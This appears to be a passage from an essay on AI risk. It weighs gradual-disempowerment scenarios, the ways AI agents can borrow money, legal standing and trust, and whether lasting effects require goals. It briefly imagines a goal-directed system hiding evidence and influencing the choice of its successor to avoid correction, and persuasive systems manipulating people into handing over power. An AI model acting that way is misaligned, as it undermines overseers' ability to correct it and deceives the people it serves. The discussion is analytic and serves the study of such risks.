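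*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The changes they describe could themselves interrupt that progress. If households lose their incomes, companies that sell to them lose customers, and angry voters may restrict AI while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to fail because losing economic influence also weakens people's influence over politics and culture. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how whole societies would respond to something that hasn't happened before.

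Grace compares AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do things no individual could, yet people mostly keep them under control. One possible reason is that corporations are made up of people, who can report crimes, refuse orders or leave. Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen to institutions in general if they were no longer made up of people.

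### Lending an agent money and trust

A person who lives and works among others can draw on them to achieve a purpose. They can pay strangers to help, and their legal standing lets them own property and enforce contracts. People who trust them don't need to check everything they do, and employees and friends can act for them when they are elsewhere. If an AI system had to earn all this for itself, its lack of social ties would severely limit it.

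But people can lend most of it. The selling program of 2010 owned nothing, yet it had authority to sell $4.1 billion worth of contracts on an exchange whose members would honour the trades. The fund company wanted to protect an investment, but the program only had to follow its 9% rule. Access can also be given unintentionally. One way Morris's worm got into computers was through a feature that let users of certain other machines log in without a password.

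A lender can usually take these things back, and may be slow to offer them. Grace points out that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A company may therefore give an agent a spending limit and require a signature for anything above it. The loyalty that comes from a shared purpose is also hard to lend. A founder's partners may work without pay for a year because they believe in the company, but an agent's suppliers will stop working for it once somebody cancels its credit card.

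Borrowed standing is thus enough for a system to have large effects, though people can still stop it by dismissing it. This becomes harder as they depend on it more. A firm can easily dismiss an agent that only orders its stationery, but if agents run its purchasing, payroll and customer service, and the staff who used to do that work have gone, dismissing them could mean closing the firm. Grace also imagines that very persuasive systems might get people to hand over power willingly by claiming to be an oppressed minority. Such systems would presumably have goals of their own, so this case isn't evidence that a system without broad goals can have large effects.

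### Direction and persistence

The worm and the flash crash had large but brief effects. Most prices recovered within about half an hour, and administrators removed the worm within days. Neither program kept steering events towards a particular outcome. One could argue that doing so requires a goal, which would support a weaker form of the third premise.

An AI system can have a large, lasting effect in one direction without having a broad goal. Suppose many banks use the same model to assess ten million loan applications a year, and a flaw in its training data leads it to wrongly reject 1% of them, nearly all from small towns. That is 100,000 applications every year for as long as the banks use the model. Over a decade, businesses in those towns would close and residents would move away, although the model had only ever scored one form at a time.

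The model would not try to preserve this effect, so the wrongful rejections would end if the banks discovered the flaw and replaced the model. A system with the goal of keeping money out of small towns would have a reason to hide the evidence, influence the choice of its successor or find some other method. A goal matters when somebody tries to stop the effect, because an agent with a goal can adjust its behaviour to get around the obstacle.

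Gradual disempowerment lies between these cases. It does not require any AI system to defend anything, but competition would still work against people who resisted. If one company kept its human staff, a cheaper rival could take its customers, and if one country taxed AI heavily, investors could move elsewhere. This pressure would continue because companies, investors and governments would keep pursuing their ordinary goals. People could stop it by withdrawing the AI systems, but they would have to agree to do so together, before they became too dependent on them.
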